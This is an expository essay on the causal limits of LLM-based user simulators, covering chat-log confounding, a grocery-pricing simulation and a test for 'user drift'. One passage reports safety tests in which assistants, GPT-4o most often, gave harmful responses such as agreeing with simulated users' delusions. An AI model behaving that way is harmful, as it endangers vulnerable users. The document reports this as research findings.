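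### What a chat log leaves out

WildChat has no measure of users' loneliness before or after they talked to ChatGPT. Its records distinguish users by a hashed IP address and a country, but these simulators learn from one conversation at a time. A person who wrote every night for a year would appear to the simulator as a few hundred unrelated conversations. Their friends, job and health would appear only if they mentioned them, which is also true of the Reddit study of Replika users.

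Even users' opinions of the replies are mostly missing from conversation records. To train simulators that rate the assistant, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* had Gemini 3.1 Pro read WildChat and write down what users were probably thinking, with a rating out of five. Gemini did this 238,636 times and classed 84.6% of the users' reactions as neutral, so a user's next message is often little evidence of what they thought of the last reply. The paper tested the simulators' ratings mainly against more of Gemini's ratings, but also against ratings by real users. A developer could have Gemini estimate users' loneliness in the same way, but the scores would then reflect what Gemini associates with lonely people.

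*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls on researchers to collect conversations together with psychological measures of the people who had them. It warns that scores estimated from someone's language alone are weak approximations that may hold only in one context.

Logs also contain little information about people who stop using a product. UserLM learns to produce the same end marker whether the user got an answer, lost patience or went out to meet friends. Gul and colleagues removed conversations with only one user message, which makes sense for studying longer exchanges but leaves out everyone who quit after the first reply. This omission could make replies seem to affect loneliness when they don't. In an invented example, 100 lonely people and 100 others get a warm first reply, and another 100 of each get a plain one. The only people who leave are half of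 the lonely people who got the plain reply. Lonely people then make up 50% of those who continue after a warm reply and 33% of those who continue after a plain one. A simulator trained on the remaining conversations would write lonelier messages after warm replies, although those replies made nobody lonelier.

### Why a logged reply can work like an experiment

Despite these gaps, logs may contain good causal evidence about what a user writes next. This claim is based on reasoning about how chat logs are produced, not on tests of these simulators.

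An assistant reads the conversation so far and produces a reply, usually with some randomness. It can't know that the user has been lonely for years unless something in the conversation suggests it. If many conversations are identical up to that point, the lonely users among them are no more likely than the others to get a warm reply. Loneliness can affect the reply only through the text, and the simulator has the same text. With h for the conversation so far and a for the reply, this means that:

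P(next message | h, do(a)) = P(next message | h, a)

The right-hand side is what a log-trained simulator learns to estimate. It never needs to find out who is lonely.

In another invented group of 1,000 users, 300 are lonely. Of these, 80% open with a sad message, as do 20% of the other 700. The assistant replies warmly to 75% of sad messages and 25% of ordinary ones. In their next message, 60% of lonely users and 20% of the others mention being alone, whatever the reply.

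| | Got warm replies | Of these, mention being alone | Got plain replies | Of these, mention being alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad opening message (380) | 285 | 129 (45.3%) | 95 | 43 (45.3%) |
| Ordinary opening message (620) | 155 | 37 (23.9%) | 465 | 111 (23.9%) |
| All users (1,000) | 440 | 166 (37.7%) | 560 | 154 (27.5%) |

In the bottom row, warm replies appear to lead people to talk about being alone. The difference disappears within each kind of opening message, even though the table doesn't separate lonely users from the rest. A simulator that takes the opening message into account would correctly predict no effect.

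Statisticians call the required condition *sequential ignorability*: at each step, given everything on record so far, the next treatment is unrelated to how the person would respond to each option. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) describe an assistant as a policy that turns the conversation so far into a reply or a set of probabilities for replies, which fits this condition. They say that estimating the effect of a message in the middle of a conversation requires sequential assumptions of this kind, beyond randomly assigning people to a chatbot.

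*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) supports this by explaining how the condition can fail. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert will predict a prize whichever box someone opens, because every opened box in the records had one. If the model then picks a box itself, without knowing where the prize is, it will still predict a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. In symbols, P(prize | box) is 1 and P(prize | do(box)) is ½.

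The expert's choice is misleading because the expert knew something the records omit. An assistant that has only the transcript has no such private knowledge, so its replies reveal nothing about the user beyond what the transcript already contains. Ortega and colleagues don't discuss user simulators, but they conclude that predictions of this kind go wrong only when a hidden factor influences both the action and what follows.

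The same reasoning applies to a whole conversation. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the user's messages and the assistant's replies, each given what came before. A developer can keep the simulator's probabilities for the user's messages, swap in a different assistant and generate new conversations. If the simulator is accurate, these conversations will show how the same population of users would talk to the new assistant.

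This provides the effect of sending one message instead of another. The effect of a "warm conversation" is harder to learn, because the user helps to make a conversation warm. Fresh and Shin give the example of a therapist and an internet troll who both talk to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll provokes it, so the rudeness of each conversation partly depends on the person. Single messages also have several features. If warm replies are longer and ask more questions, a simulator could predict their effect correctly without showing whether warmth caused it.

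### Where the argument breaks down

The simulator must have everything that influenced the assistant's reply, and often it doesn't, because many assistants keep memories of earlier conversations or follow a hidden system prompt, which may include instructions the user wrote months ago. Suppose that, in the example above, the assistant's memory records which users are lonely. Among people who open with a sad message, the assistant now sends warm replies to 75% of the lonely ones and 25% of the others. After warm replies, 115 of 215 people mention being alone (53.5%), compared with 57 of 165 after plain ones (34.5%). The replies still have no effect, but a simulator without the memory would forecast a 19-point gap.

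Ortega and colleagues point out that more data can't fix this problem, even if the records contain every possible sequence of events. The error is smaller when the visible text already contains a lot of information about the person. If a man has written about his loneliness for an hour, the assistant's memory probably adds little. But a simulator can also miss part of the visible text. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM on at most 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words, so in a long conversation ChatGPT may have had text that UserLM lacked.

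Combining records from several products causes a similar problem. If a companion app attracts lonelier people and sends warmer replies than a coding assistant, a warm reply is evidence of which product the user chose. Unless its input includes the product, a simulator will mistake that choice for an effect of the reply. Suh and colleagues' WildChat training data has a mild version of this problem because it includes conversations with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If different kinds of people used the two models, the style of a reply would be correlated with the kind of user.

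The intent is another weak point, because GPT-4o wrote it after reading the whole conversation. For example, a man might ask for a soup recipe and get a warm reply that asks about his evening. He mentions that he is eating alone again, and they talk for an hour. GPT-4o then summarises his intent as wanting a recipe and some company. If the reply had been plain, he would have taken the recipe and left, and the summary would mention only the recipe. UserLM could therefore learn that people who want company talk about being alone, and miss that the warm reply prompted him to talk about it. Intents written from the opening message alone would avoid this.

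Even complete records can show how users react to different kinds of reply only if the assistant sometimes sent each kind in the same situation. ChatGPT probably answers nearly every despairing message with sympathy. If it sent a brisk answer to one in 1,000 such messages, a log with 5,000 of them would contain about five examples, and the simulator would have to extrapolate from other situations. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) eases this difficulty by studying changes in style, such as making a text more formal, instead of the effects of exact texts. A person can make almost any message more formal, but the logs show how users react to a brisk answer only if some assistant sent one. Suh and colleagues also warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant. An assistant that becomes much colder or warmer than ChatGPT will soon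 send replies that are rare in the simulator's training data.

Where examples are scarce, the simulator probably relies on what the underlying model learned from web text, in which people often reply to someone they know. A friend may write gently in a forum because of a divorce that the thread never mentions, so the gentle tone is a clue about the person receiving the reply. In common situations, fine-tuning on chat logs should weaken the simulator's tendency to infer things about the user from the tone of a reply, but the tendency may remain intact in rare ones. Simulators that are only prompted to play a user don't get this correction, which may contribute to user drift.

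The argument also covers only what appears in the logs. If a developer asks UserLM how lonely a user will be next month, the answer has to come from other training text, such as surveys, forum posts and articles. Linking the logs to a later loneliness questionnaire would help, because the assistant's replies would still be independent of users' hidden traits. But users decide how often to come back and how long to talk, so the link between hours of use and loneliness would remain as confounded as it was in the four-week ChatGPT trial.

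### Causal claims in training text

Language models also learn from text that simply asserts a cause, such as some of the headlines about the four-week ChatGPT trial. If many articles claim that chatbots make people lonely, a model will assign a higher probability to loneliness when it describes a chatbot user a month later. Its forecast depends on how often and how confidently people repeat the claim, and a headline about a withdrawn finding can affect it as much as a careful trial.

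Researchers' summaries add to this. Mitchell and colleagues write that several studies indicate that emotional interactions with chatbots "can increase feelings of loneliness", but don't mention whether those studies assigned chatbot use or only observed it. A model trained on that sentence would learn that these interactions can increase loneliness without learning that the causal claim is in doubt.

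Causal claims in text can help a simulator when they come from reports of randomised trials, which may be its best source on delayed outcomes. But readers can't tell from a forecast whether it came from a trial, a correlation or a headline. The wording of the question may also matter, since a prompt that resembles a news story about AI companions could produce a gloomier forecast than one that resembles an advertisement for them.

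Simulated results could make the problem worse. Ortega and colleagues warn that when a model's output becomes part of its later training data, training only confirms the model's mistakes. If a developer publishes a simulated finding that warm replies make people lonelier, the next simulator may learn from it as though it were evidence.

### A simulator with its causes written down

Researchers can specify causes for a simulator instead of leaving it to pick them up from text. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated patient a causal graph of events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations. An arrow means that one triggers, worsens or maintains another, and some arrows run both ways. One patient, Victoria, is a 23-year-old who was left afraid by a car accident, so she avoids travel and misses work. A model called the Observer draws the graph from a description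 of the patient. A second model, the Actor, plays the patient, and some of the arrows stay hidden until something in the conversation brings them out.

The arrows are based on 516 published psychotherapy case reports. GPT-5 expanded these into 3,096 patient profiles and wrote the example graphs used to train the Observer. Li and colleagues then trained the Observer further with reinforcement learning. The most heavily weighted part of the reward was GPT-5-mini's rating of how plausible each arrow was, given the patient's complaints. The reward also rose when the Observer connected more of the patient's symptoms and fell when it drew more than ten arrows. Clinicians defined the types of dot and decided which kinds of arrow patients might not notice in themselves.

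The arrows are therefore causal claims taken from text and filtered by language models for plausibility. A case report reflects more expertise than a headline, but it describes a clinician's understanding of one person and provides no evidence of how that person would have fared under different circumstances.

Li and colleagues had the Observer read each finished conversation and draw a new graph from it, then trained the Actor to prefer conversations whose new graph resembled the original. This makes the patient's behaviour fit the arrows, whether or not the arrows are true. If a graph had an arrow from chatbot use to loneliness, a good Actor would talk about feeling emptier after each chat, and the Observer would recover the arrow. If the arrow ran the other way, the Actor would talk about opening the app because the flat was quiet, and would score just as well.

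In automatic tests, SimAI's simulated patients were more varied than those of three earlier simulators, scoring 0.39 out of 1 for variety of meaning and 0.97 for variety of behaviour. They matched their profiles slightly less closely than the best earlier simulator's patients did (0.94 against 0.99).

Thirty mental health professionals and trainees also interviewed a patient from each simulator for 15 minutes. They gave SimAI the highest average scores for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and resemblance to real patients (4.47), but rated it below the best earlier simulator for staying in role (3.87 against 4.47). These are good results for one of SimAI's two intended uses, letting trainees practise interviews.

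The other use of these simulators is safety testing. Li and colleagues had 42 simulated users hold long conversations with three assistants and found that GPT-4o gave harmful responses most often and Claude Opus 4.5 least often. Whether the simulator has learned the correct causal directions matters less here, because agreeing with a delusion is a bad response whatever caused the delusion. But because the users were simulated, the results describe only what the assistants wrote, not effects on real people's health.

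Ratings of realism can't show that the arrows are right, because opposite arrows can produce the same patient. With L for loneliness and U for heavy use, the probability of finding both in one person can be written in two ways:

P(L) × P(U | L) = P(U) × P(L | U)

The same mix of people could arise because loneliness leads to heavy chatbot use or because heavy use leads to loneliness. A clinician who interviewed patients from each version would find them equally familiar. The two versions differ only when somebody intervenes, since taking the chatbot away would reduce loneliness if use leads to it but leave it unchanged if loneliness leads to use.

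Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that the graphs match the mechanisms in real patients, and they call for checks against long-term data on people. They compared SimAI with versions that lacked the graph or some of the training, and GPT-5 rated the full version as more authentic (4.3 out of 5, against 3.7 without the graph). Testing a version with some of the graph's arrows reversed would also have been useful. If that version had seemed just as authentic, the ratings would have depended on whether the patients' stories were coherent, not whether they were true. Testing the arrows would require intervening on real people, such as with the two-week break from ChatGPT, and comparing the change in their loneliness with the change that the graph predicts.

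## A simulated pricing experiment in which other things changed with the price

Checking a simulator against a real experiment is much easier when the treatment is a price, because researchers can change a price at will and people can say immediately whether they would buy. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) asked real people whether they would buy groceries at different prices, and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer the same question as a shopper.

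The experiment used a top-selling product from each of 40 grocery categories, such as Coca-Cola, eggs and toilet paper, at eleven prices ranging from zero to twice the product's regular price at Walmart. The prompt described the model as a customer in a grocery store and contained a product, its price and the question of whether the model would buy it. GPT-4o-mini answered 50 times for each product at each price, or 22,000 times in all. A representative sample of 991 Americans answered the question for all 40 products at randomly drawn prices, or about 90 people for each product at each price.

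People bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases rose at first and then fell, so its demand curve was an upside-down U. A price of zero is unusual and probably rare in training data, but the curve kept its shape when Gui and Toubia excluded that price. A shop relying on the simulation would conclude that it could sell more of its cheapest goods by raising their prices.

The simulated purchase rates were also far from the human ones. With almost the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini's rates differed from the human rates by 53 percentage points on average. Answering "50%" every time would have been more accurate, since that can never be off by more than 50 points.

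### What else the model changed

Only the price differed from one prompt to the next. To find out what else might have changed, Gui and Toubia left blanks in the prompt for the model to fill in: what the customer paid last time, what a competing brand costs, and how many days remain before the product expires. The values the model filled in for all three went up with the price.

The past price is the clearest sign of confounding, because today's price can't change what somebody paid last month. A twelve-pack of Coca-Cola normally costs $8.26. If the prompt gives a price of $16.52, a likely explanation is an expensive shop where everything costs more. The customer is then used to high prices, and the rival brand is expensive too. If the prompt gives $1.65, the explanation might be old stock that is about to expire. In a real experiment, a computer assigns the price at random, so people who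 see $16.52 have, on average, the same shops, habits and memories as people who see $1.65.

This could explain the hump, since shoppers might well avoid cheap food that is about to go off. But the evidence is indirect, because the blanks and the purchase question were in separate prompts. The results therefore don't show that an early expiry date affected the model's answers about buying. Something else may have led it to turn down cheap groceries.

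The model's guesses were reasonable descriptions of ordinary shopping. Expensive shops tend to stock expensive competing products, and a model that hadn't learned this would describe the world less accurately. But the same knowledge causes confounding when a researcher wants to change the price and hold everything else constant.

### One prompt for two questions

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to the prompt. They define a prompting strategy as a rule that turns questions into prompts, and call it ambiguous if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. The shopping prompt could stand for either of these:

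- What would customers do if somebody *set* the price to $16.52? The answer comes from P(Y | do(A)).
- What do customers do when the price *happens to be* $16.52? The answer comes from P(Y | A).

They then prove that no model can answer every question correctly under an ambiguous strategy. If two questions with different correct answers both become the prompt p, a model f returns f(p) for both, so at least one of its answers is wrong. A prompt that only describes a user getting warm replies is ambiguous in the same way, since it fits both the 42.9% and the 23% from the earlier invented example.

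The theorem doesn't show which reading a model will adopt. Gui and Toubia argue, plausibly, that a model trained mostly on observational data will adopt the observational one. But the theorem also allows for a model that always adopts the interventional reading, which would suit a developer who asks only about interventions. Gui and Toubia's claim that better training data and fine-tuning can't fully solve the problem therefore applies to a model that has to answer both kinds of question. It is less convincing for a simulator built only to compare replies.

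Adding detail to a prompt can open it to more interpretations. Gui and Toubia describe a customer who has read an article about sugar and health, and who then sees regular Coke at $4.99 with a soda tax. An experimenter might have set the price, shown people the article or drawn attention to the sugar, and each possibility corresponds to a different causal question. A prompt about a student who has just moved, talks to a chatbot for two hours a day and gets warm replies is ambiguous in the same way.

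### Listed facts get too much attention

The standard way to deal with confounding is to control for the variables that cause it, which in a simulation means writing them into the prompt. Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o-mini invent 500 personas for each product, with details such as age, income and household size, and then showed every persona every price. The average demand curve moved closer to the human one but was still wrong.

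The researchers then fixed the price of a competing brand at $8.26 in the Coca-Cola prompt so that the model would not guess it. The simulated customers now bought Coca-Cola if it cost $8.26 or less and refused it if it cost more. Real shoppers differ in how much they like Coke, and many never look at the other brand. The simulated customers based their decision on the rival's price because the prompt mentioned it. Psychologists call this *focalism*, giving too much weight to whatever has been brought to one's attention.

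The step may be so sharp partly because the personas answered at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most likely answer, so a persona with a 51% chance of buying would buy every time. Still, 500 different personas should have differed in the most they would pay, and it is hard to see why they would all stop buying at the rival's price unless the prompt had made that price so prominent.

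Researchers who analyze human data don't face this trade-off, because they can record someone's income and adjust for it after the purchase. A simulator is given the persona before it generates a decision, so each added fact may remove some confounding while making the decision less like a real one.

Gui and Toubia looked for the point at which adding facts about a person starts to increase the simulator's error. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had asked more than 2,000 people over 500 questions and repeated the pricing study with them, so the prompt could include a real person's traits. Gui and Toubia began with 14 demographic facts and worked up to 30 variables, adding measures such as attitudes to spending, financial literacy and, last, personality. The error fell at first and then rose. They suggest focalism as the reason, but they added the traits in only one order,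 so the later ones might have increased the error because they were irrelevant to groceries or because the prompt had become long.

This objection makes it riskier to rely on a detailed persona when simulating loneliness. Suppose a prompt describes a woman who is lonely, has two close friends and moved house in March, and she asks the assistant for help with a spreadsheet. A real woman might think only about the spreadsheet for twenty minutes. The simulated one may mention her empty flat in her second message, because her loneliness is one of the few details in the prompt.

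### Telling the model about the experiment

In experiments on people, researchers usually keep participants *blind* by hiding the design from them, so that nobody acts to please the experimenter. Gui and Toubia recommend *unblinding* the simulator. Their unblinded prompt tells the model that it is an expert predicting a customer's answers, that the price was drawn at random between a stated minimum and maximum, and that the customer sees one price and doesn't know about the draw. Because the price was drawn at random, a high price is no longer a reason for the model to assume that the shop is expensive.

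They tested this on GPT models from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1, including some reasoning models. The average error fell for every model, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini it fell by a quarter, but the model's purchase rates were still about 40 points from the human ones.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth, with these average errors (0.1 means 10 percentage points):

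| | Tested with the blinded prompt | Tested with the unblinded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned with the blinded prompt | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned with the unblinded prompt | 0.130 | 0.113 |

Fine-tuning on answers from a real randomised experiment helped far more than unblinding did, even when the prompt remained ambiguous. Unblinding improved the results further with almost no extra effort. Gui and Toubia argue that unblinding matters more when the training data mixes experiments with ordinary records, because the model otherwise has no way to distinguish which patterns are causal. A developer who combined the four-week ChatGPT trial with everyday chat logs would face this problem. So would one who used the trial alone, since it assigned the voice but let people choose how many minutes they used the chatbot. The training examples would need to state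 what was assigned and what people chose.

It is unclear which part of the unblinded prompt made the difference. It changed the model's role from customer to expert and revealed both the price range and the random draw. The range is a strong hint, because the regular price lies exactly in the middle of it. An expert prompt that gave the range but left out the random draw would have helped separate these explanations. In another test, the model's forecasts changed with the set of prices in the experiment, although each person saw only one price and couldn't have been affected by the others. Telling GPT-4o-mini that the set was arbitrary didn't fix this. Two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, were more consistent.

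The measure of error is a bigger concern. It compares forecast and actual purchase rates at each price, whereas a causal effect is the difference between the rates at two prices. Suppose 60% of people buy at a low price and 40% at a high one. A simulator that forecasts 30% and 10% is off by 30 points at each price but gets the effect right. One that forecasts 50% at both prices is off by only 10 points but predicts no effect. A smaller error is therefore weak evidence that unblinding removed the confounding.

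*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) evaluated the same simulated people on how realistic their answers were and how accurately they reproduced treatment effects. The two measures were only weakly related, and making the answers more realistic sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate.

### From an expensive Coke to a warm assistant

Gui and Toubia didn't study loneliness or conversations with assistants, so applying their result to either is an inference. But the mechanism carries over easily. Suppose a developer gives a simulator the persona of a 35-year-old accountant and runs it twice, once with a plain assistant and once with one that opens by saying it has missed him. Nothing in the persona explains why an assistant would talk to him like that. The most likely explanation, given the model's training text, is that he has used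 a companion app for months and wanted someone to talk to.

The simulator has then silently turned him into a man who sought out a warm assistant. If asked how many friends he saw last week, he might give a lower number than his twin with the plain assistant, just as the shopper recalled a higher price. A month later he might also report more loneliness, and the developer would blame the assistant's warmth. Lin and colleagues, who name the pricing study as the closest earlier work, have since found user drift in simulated conversations about books and films. The risk is probably greatest for simulators that developers only prompt to play a user, since fine-tuning on chat logs should weaken such guesses, at least when the simulator predicts the next message.

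### Could a simulated coin toss survive a long conversation?

Applying Gui and Toubia's remedy here would mean telling the simulator that a coin toss decided whether the accountant got the warm assistant or the plain one, and that the accountant doesn't know this. The simulator would then have no need to explain the warmth by the accountant's history. But the pricing study involved no conversations, and several things are harder in a conversation.

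An expert can predict a purchase without speaking for the user, but a user simulator has to write what the user types. It must use the coin toss to infer who the accountant is, but write his messages as if he didn't know about it. If his messages reflect that knowledge, he may become suspicious of the warmth or play along with it, as study participants might if they had guessed the study's purpose.

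The prompt also has to describe the coin toss exactly. A random draw fully determines a price, but only part of what an assistant writes. If the warm assistant asks about the accountant's divorce in its sixth reply, that is because he mentioned it in his fifth message. Describing the *replies* as random would be false, and could teach the simulator to ignore what they respond to. The prompt should instead describe the assistant's general manner as random, and the simulator would have to separate that manner from the content for the rest of the conversation.

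Small lapses would add up, because whatever the simulated user writes becomes a fact for later messages. Suppose each message to a warm assistant has a 2% chance of adding a lonely detail that wouldn't have appeared with a plain one. After 30 messages, about 45% of the simulated users in the warm arm would have at least one such detail. Mentioning the coin toss only when asking for the forecast would be too late, because the transcript would already describe a lonelier man.

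Unblinding might also introduce distortions. A prompt about people randomly assigned to warm or plain assistants resembles the description of a study on chatbots and loneliness. The model's training data may include the findings of such studies, or headlines about them, accurate or not, so the model might produce the expected result. It might also simulate the kind of people who join paid trials. Gui and Toubia make a similar point about shops, since those that run pricing experiments may have unusual customers. Naming the assistant's manner also draws attention to it, whereas a real user who wants a recipe may hardly notice it.

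Even a simulator that handled all this perfectly would have learned only that warmth was unrelated to who the user was. It would still need evidence about real people to forecast how warmth affects lonely users and others.

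## Google DeepMind's test for simulated users who change with the treatment

Gui and Toubia asked their simulated shoppers what they had paid last time, and the answers showed that the shoppers had changed. Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this kind of question into a general test for simulated experiments and tried to fix the experiments that failed.

They introduce the problem with two health coaches. A developer gives a simulator the persona of a 30-year-old man and runs it once with each coach. The first discusses his exercise habits and physical condition in technical terms, while the second talks about physical activity more generally. Coaches mostly save technical talk for people who train seriously, so the model may play a serious athlete in the first conversation and a less active man in the second. If the second man is more satisfied, the reason may be that his coach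 is more helpful or that he is easier to please.

A real man's fitness is set before his coach speaks, but in user drift the simulator infers it from text that already includes the coach's words. An event during the experiment can therefore change what the simulated man was like before the experiment began.

Other research shows that models readily guess who someone is from ordinary text. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers removed everything users said about themselves from chat histories and gave the rest to Llama-3.3-70B. It still identified users' countries with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.26 for always guessing the most common country. *DAIQ* (2025) reports that models may assign a gender or race to people who ask neutral questions, and that these guesses can shape later answers. In both studies, the models had the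 user's own words. Lin and colleagues set out to test whether models also guess things about the user from the assistant's words, which user drift requires.

### Two groups of people behind one persona

Let L now stand for the persona and X for everything that is true of the user, including what the persona leaves out. A real trial estimates the average outcome under treatment a as:

E[Y(a) | L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | L)

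The sum runs over all the kinds of people who fit the persona. A simulator that has learned from ordinary records instead gives:

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | A = a, L)

Both lines have the same first factor, how a given kind of person responds to the treatment. They differ only in the second, the mix of people. The simulator draws on people who fit the persona and tend to get that treatment, so the mix can differ between arms even though the prompt describes the same person.

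The invented example of 1,000 chatbot users, in the version where warm replies lower everyone's risk of later loneliness by 5 points, shows how much this matters. Suppose the persona doesn't mention loneliness. These are the shares who would be lonely a month later if each group got each kind of reply:

| | With warm replies | With plain replies |
|---|---|---|
| People who tend to get warm replies (63% lonely at the start) | 42.9% | 47.9% |
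| People who tend to get plain replies (10% lonely at the start) | 10.8% | 15.8% |

A drifting simulator produces only the top-left and bottom-right figures. The observed difference between them is +27.1 points. The causal effect is the difference within a row, where the people stay the same, and it is −5.0 points in both rows. The difference within a column, which Lin and colleagues call *selection bias*, is due only to who the people are and is 32.1 points in both columns.

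The three quantities are related in a simple way. Write m(a, g) for the average outcome when group g gets treatment a, with 1 for warm and 0 for plain. Then:

- Observed difference = m(1,1) − m(0,0)
- Causal effect = ½[m(1,1) − m(0,1)] + ½[m(1,0) − m(0,0)]
- Average selection bias = ½[m(1,1) − m(1,0)] + ½[m(0,1) − m(0,0)]

The last two lines add up to the first because m(0,1) and m(1,0) cancel, so the causal effect equals the observed difference minus the average selection bias. In the example, the causal effect is 27.1 − 32.1 = −5.0. The bias can also have the opposite sign, which could make a harmful treatment look harmless.

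The formula explains the error but can't correct it by itself, because calculating the bias requires the two figures that the simulator doesn't produce. The formula also assumes that both treatments are equally common. Only 38% of the users in the example got warm replies, but this makes no difference because warmth has the same effect on everyone. If warmth lowered lonely users' risk by 10 points and did nothing for the others, the true average effect would be −3.0 points, but the formula would give −3.6. This is because lonely people make up 30% of all users, but 36% of an equal mixture of users who got warm replies and users who didn't.

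### Asking about things that cannot have changed

A developer can't see all of a simulated user's traits, but can ask about some of them. Lin and colleagues borrow the *negative control outcome* from epidemiology, meaning an outcome the treatment can't affect. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* gives an example from a study of covid vaccines. The vaccines can't plausibly prevent infection in the first ten days, so if vaccinated people have fewer infections than unvaccinated people in that period, the two groups must have differed in some other way.

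According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a useful negative control must also share the sources of bias that affect the main outcome. A simulated user's blood type can't change during a chat about loneliness, but it doesn't show whether the simulator has made him lonelier.

Lin and colleagues measure the difference between the arms with the *total variation distance*, or TVD:

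TVD = ½ Σ | P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L) |

Z is the negative control, and the sum runs over its possible answers z. The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both arms and 1 if the arms have no answers in common. In the loneliness example, 63% of one arm and 10% of the other were lonely before the chat, so the distance is 0.53.

Small samples exaggerate this distance, as Lin and colleagues point out. If a trait has two equally likely values and the simulator doesn't drift, the measured distance will still average about 0.10 with 30 answers from each arm, and about 0.25 with five. A developer can estimate this baseline by running the same assistant twice and measuring the distance between the two batches of answers.

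### Three settings and six models

The experiments covered an opinion survey and conversations about books and films:

| | Opinion survey | Books and films |
|---|---|---|
| Persona at the start | Age and sex of a real respondent | Age and sex or gender of a real respondent |
| Treatment | A statement arguing that border security should be a high or a low priority | An assistant told to discuss a particular title positively or negatively |
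| Main outcome | Whether reducing illegal immigration is a high or low priority | How likely the user is to read or watch it, from 1 to 4 |
| Negative controls | Citizenship, race, political party and ideology, and answers to five other policy questions | Citizenship, race, political party and ideology, and whether the user had heard of the title before |

The titles included Tommy Orange's novel *There There* and the film *Paris, Texas*. Lin and colleagues asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so a simulated user who had just named a party couldn't adjust its next answer to match.

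Six models played the users: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B, and Gemini 3 Flash. For most of them, each setting had 100 personas, with 30 runs of each persona in each arm. Gemini 3 Flash had only ten personas and five runs because it takes a lot of computing to run.

Before any repair, the negative controls differed substantially between the arms across models and settings. The small Gemma model drifted most in the survey, but in the film setting it and GPT-OSS-20B showed very little difference between the arms. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models drift less because they are worse at inferring who would be in a given conversation.

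They support this with a memory test, asking simulated users to repeat the facts in their personas after the conversation about books. Gemma-4-31B remembered the most, and the two models that drifted little in the film setting remembered the least. That fits their explanation, but other explanations are possible. GPT-OSS often refused to answer the demographic questions about film users, and if it refuses in both arms, the arms will look alike whether or not it has drifted. The small Gemma also drifted a lot in the survey, which doesn't fit a simple rule that weak models drift less.

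### The repair loop

To reduce the drift, Lin and colleagues add the missing traits to the persona a few at a time:

1. Run every persona with both treatments and measure the distance on the negative controls.
2. If the average distance is above a chosen limit, ask the simulated users in both arms about some further traits.
3. For each persona, pick one set of answers at random, with both arms equally likely to supply it, and add it to the persona.
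4. Start new conversations in both arms with the longer persona, and repeat.

In the coaching example, the developer might ask the man how often he exercises. He says five times a week after talking to the technical coach and hardly ever after talking to the other coach. If the random draw picks the first answer, then in the next round both coaches will talk to a man who exercises five times a week, and the technical coach's vocabulary will no longer be evidence about how active he is.

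The first traits in the experiments were demographic: region, income, education, marital status, religion and how often the user attended services. The next were answers to 20 questions that a language model had written for the setting, such as how the user felt about hearing foreign languages in public, or what film genre they liked best. The developer adds traits gradually because long prompts cost more and models handle them worse, and because each fixed trait might narrow the range of people the persona represents.

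In the survey, drift fell overall across the rounds, but some models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3, drifted more after the first demographic traits were added. Drift fell in many models once the persona included religion, and again with the targeted questions. The results for conversations were less consistent. Gemma-4-31B improved with both books and films, and both versions of Qwen3 improved with films, but GPT-OSS-20B hardly changed.

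These results should worry developers who describe users by age, income and region and assume that this makes comparisons fair. Lin and colleagues recommend adding traits chosen for the experiment after these. But they always added the traits in the same order, so the chosen traits might have helped partly because the persona was longer by then. Adding 20 irrelevant traits, such as the user's favourite colour, would have helped show whether length mattered.

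### Smaller distances and stable estimates

The distance can shrink even if the drift doesn't. A longer persona makes a simulated user's answers more predictable, so they vary less by chance. With 30 answers per arm and no drift, the average distance for a yes-or-no trait is about 0.10 if half the users would say yes, but about 0.04 if 95% would. Some of the improvement over the rounds could therefore come from reduced noise. Comparing two identical assistants again in each round would show how much.

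Some of the new traits also overlap with the test's negative control questions. They include survey answers about the importance of party loyalty, government spending and border security. A simulator with these answers in its prompt can easily name the same political party in both arms. It may still give the two users different jobs, neighbourhoods or tempers, which none of the negative controls would detect. A fairer test would keep some negative controls that have little to do with the added traits.

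Some of the negative controls might change in a real experiment. One version of the survey's opening statement mentions national security, and one of the controls is a question about how high a priority dealing with terrorism should be. Real people who read that version might well give terrorism a higher priority, so a difference on that question could be a real effect of the statement, unlike a difference in race or citizenship. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the more targeted controls may be sensitive to the treatment.

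The added traits have a similar problem. The list for books and films includes the user's general mood today, which a cheerful assistant might improve. After the draw, both arms start with the same mood, which is fair, but that mood stays in the prompt throughout the conversation, which could suppress a real change.

The estimated treatment effects changed during the early rounds and then settled. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that drift had biased the first estimates, since adding traits shouldn't change the result much if the two arms already hold similar people. But other things can move an estimate too. By the last round the prompt holds more than two dozen facts about the user, and Gui and Toubia's objection about salience applies to all of them. If the listed facts have too much influence on the simulated user, the estimate could settle on an effect that real people wouldn't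 show.

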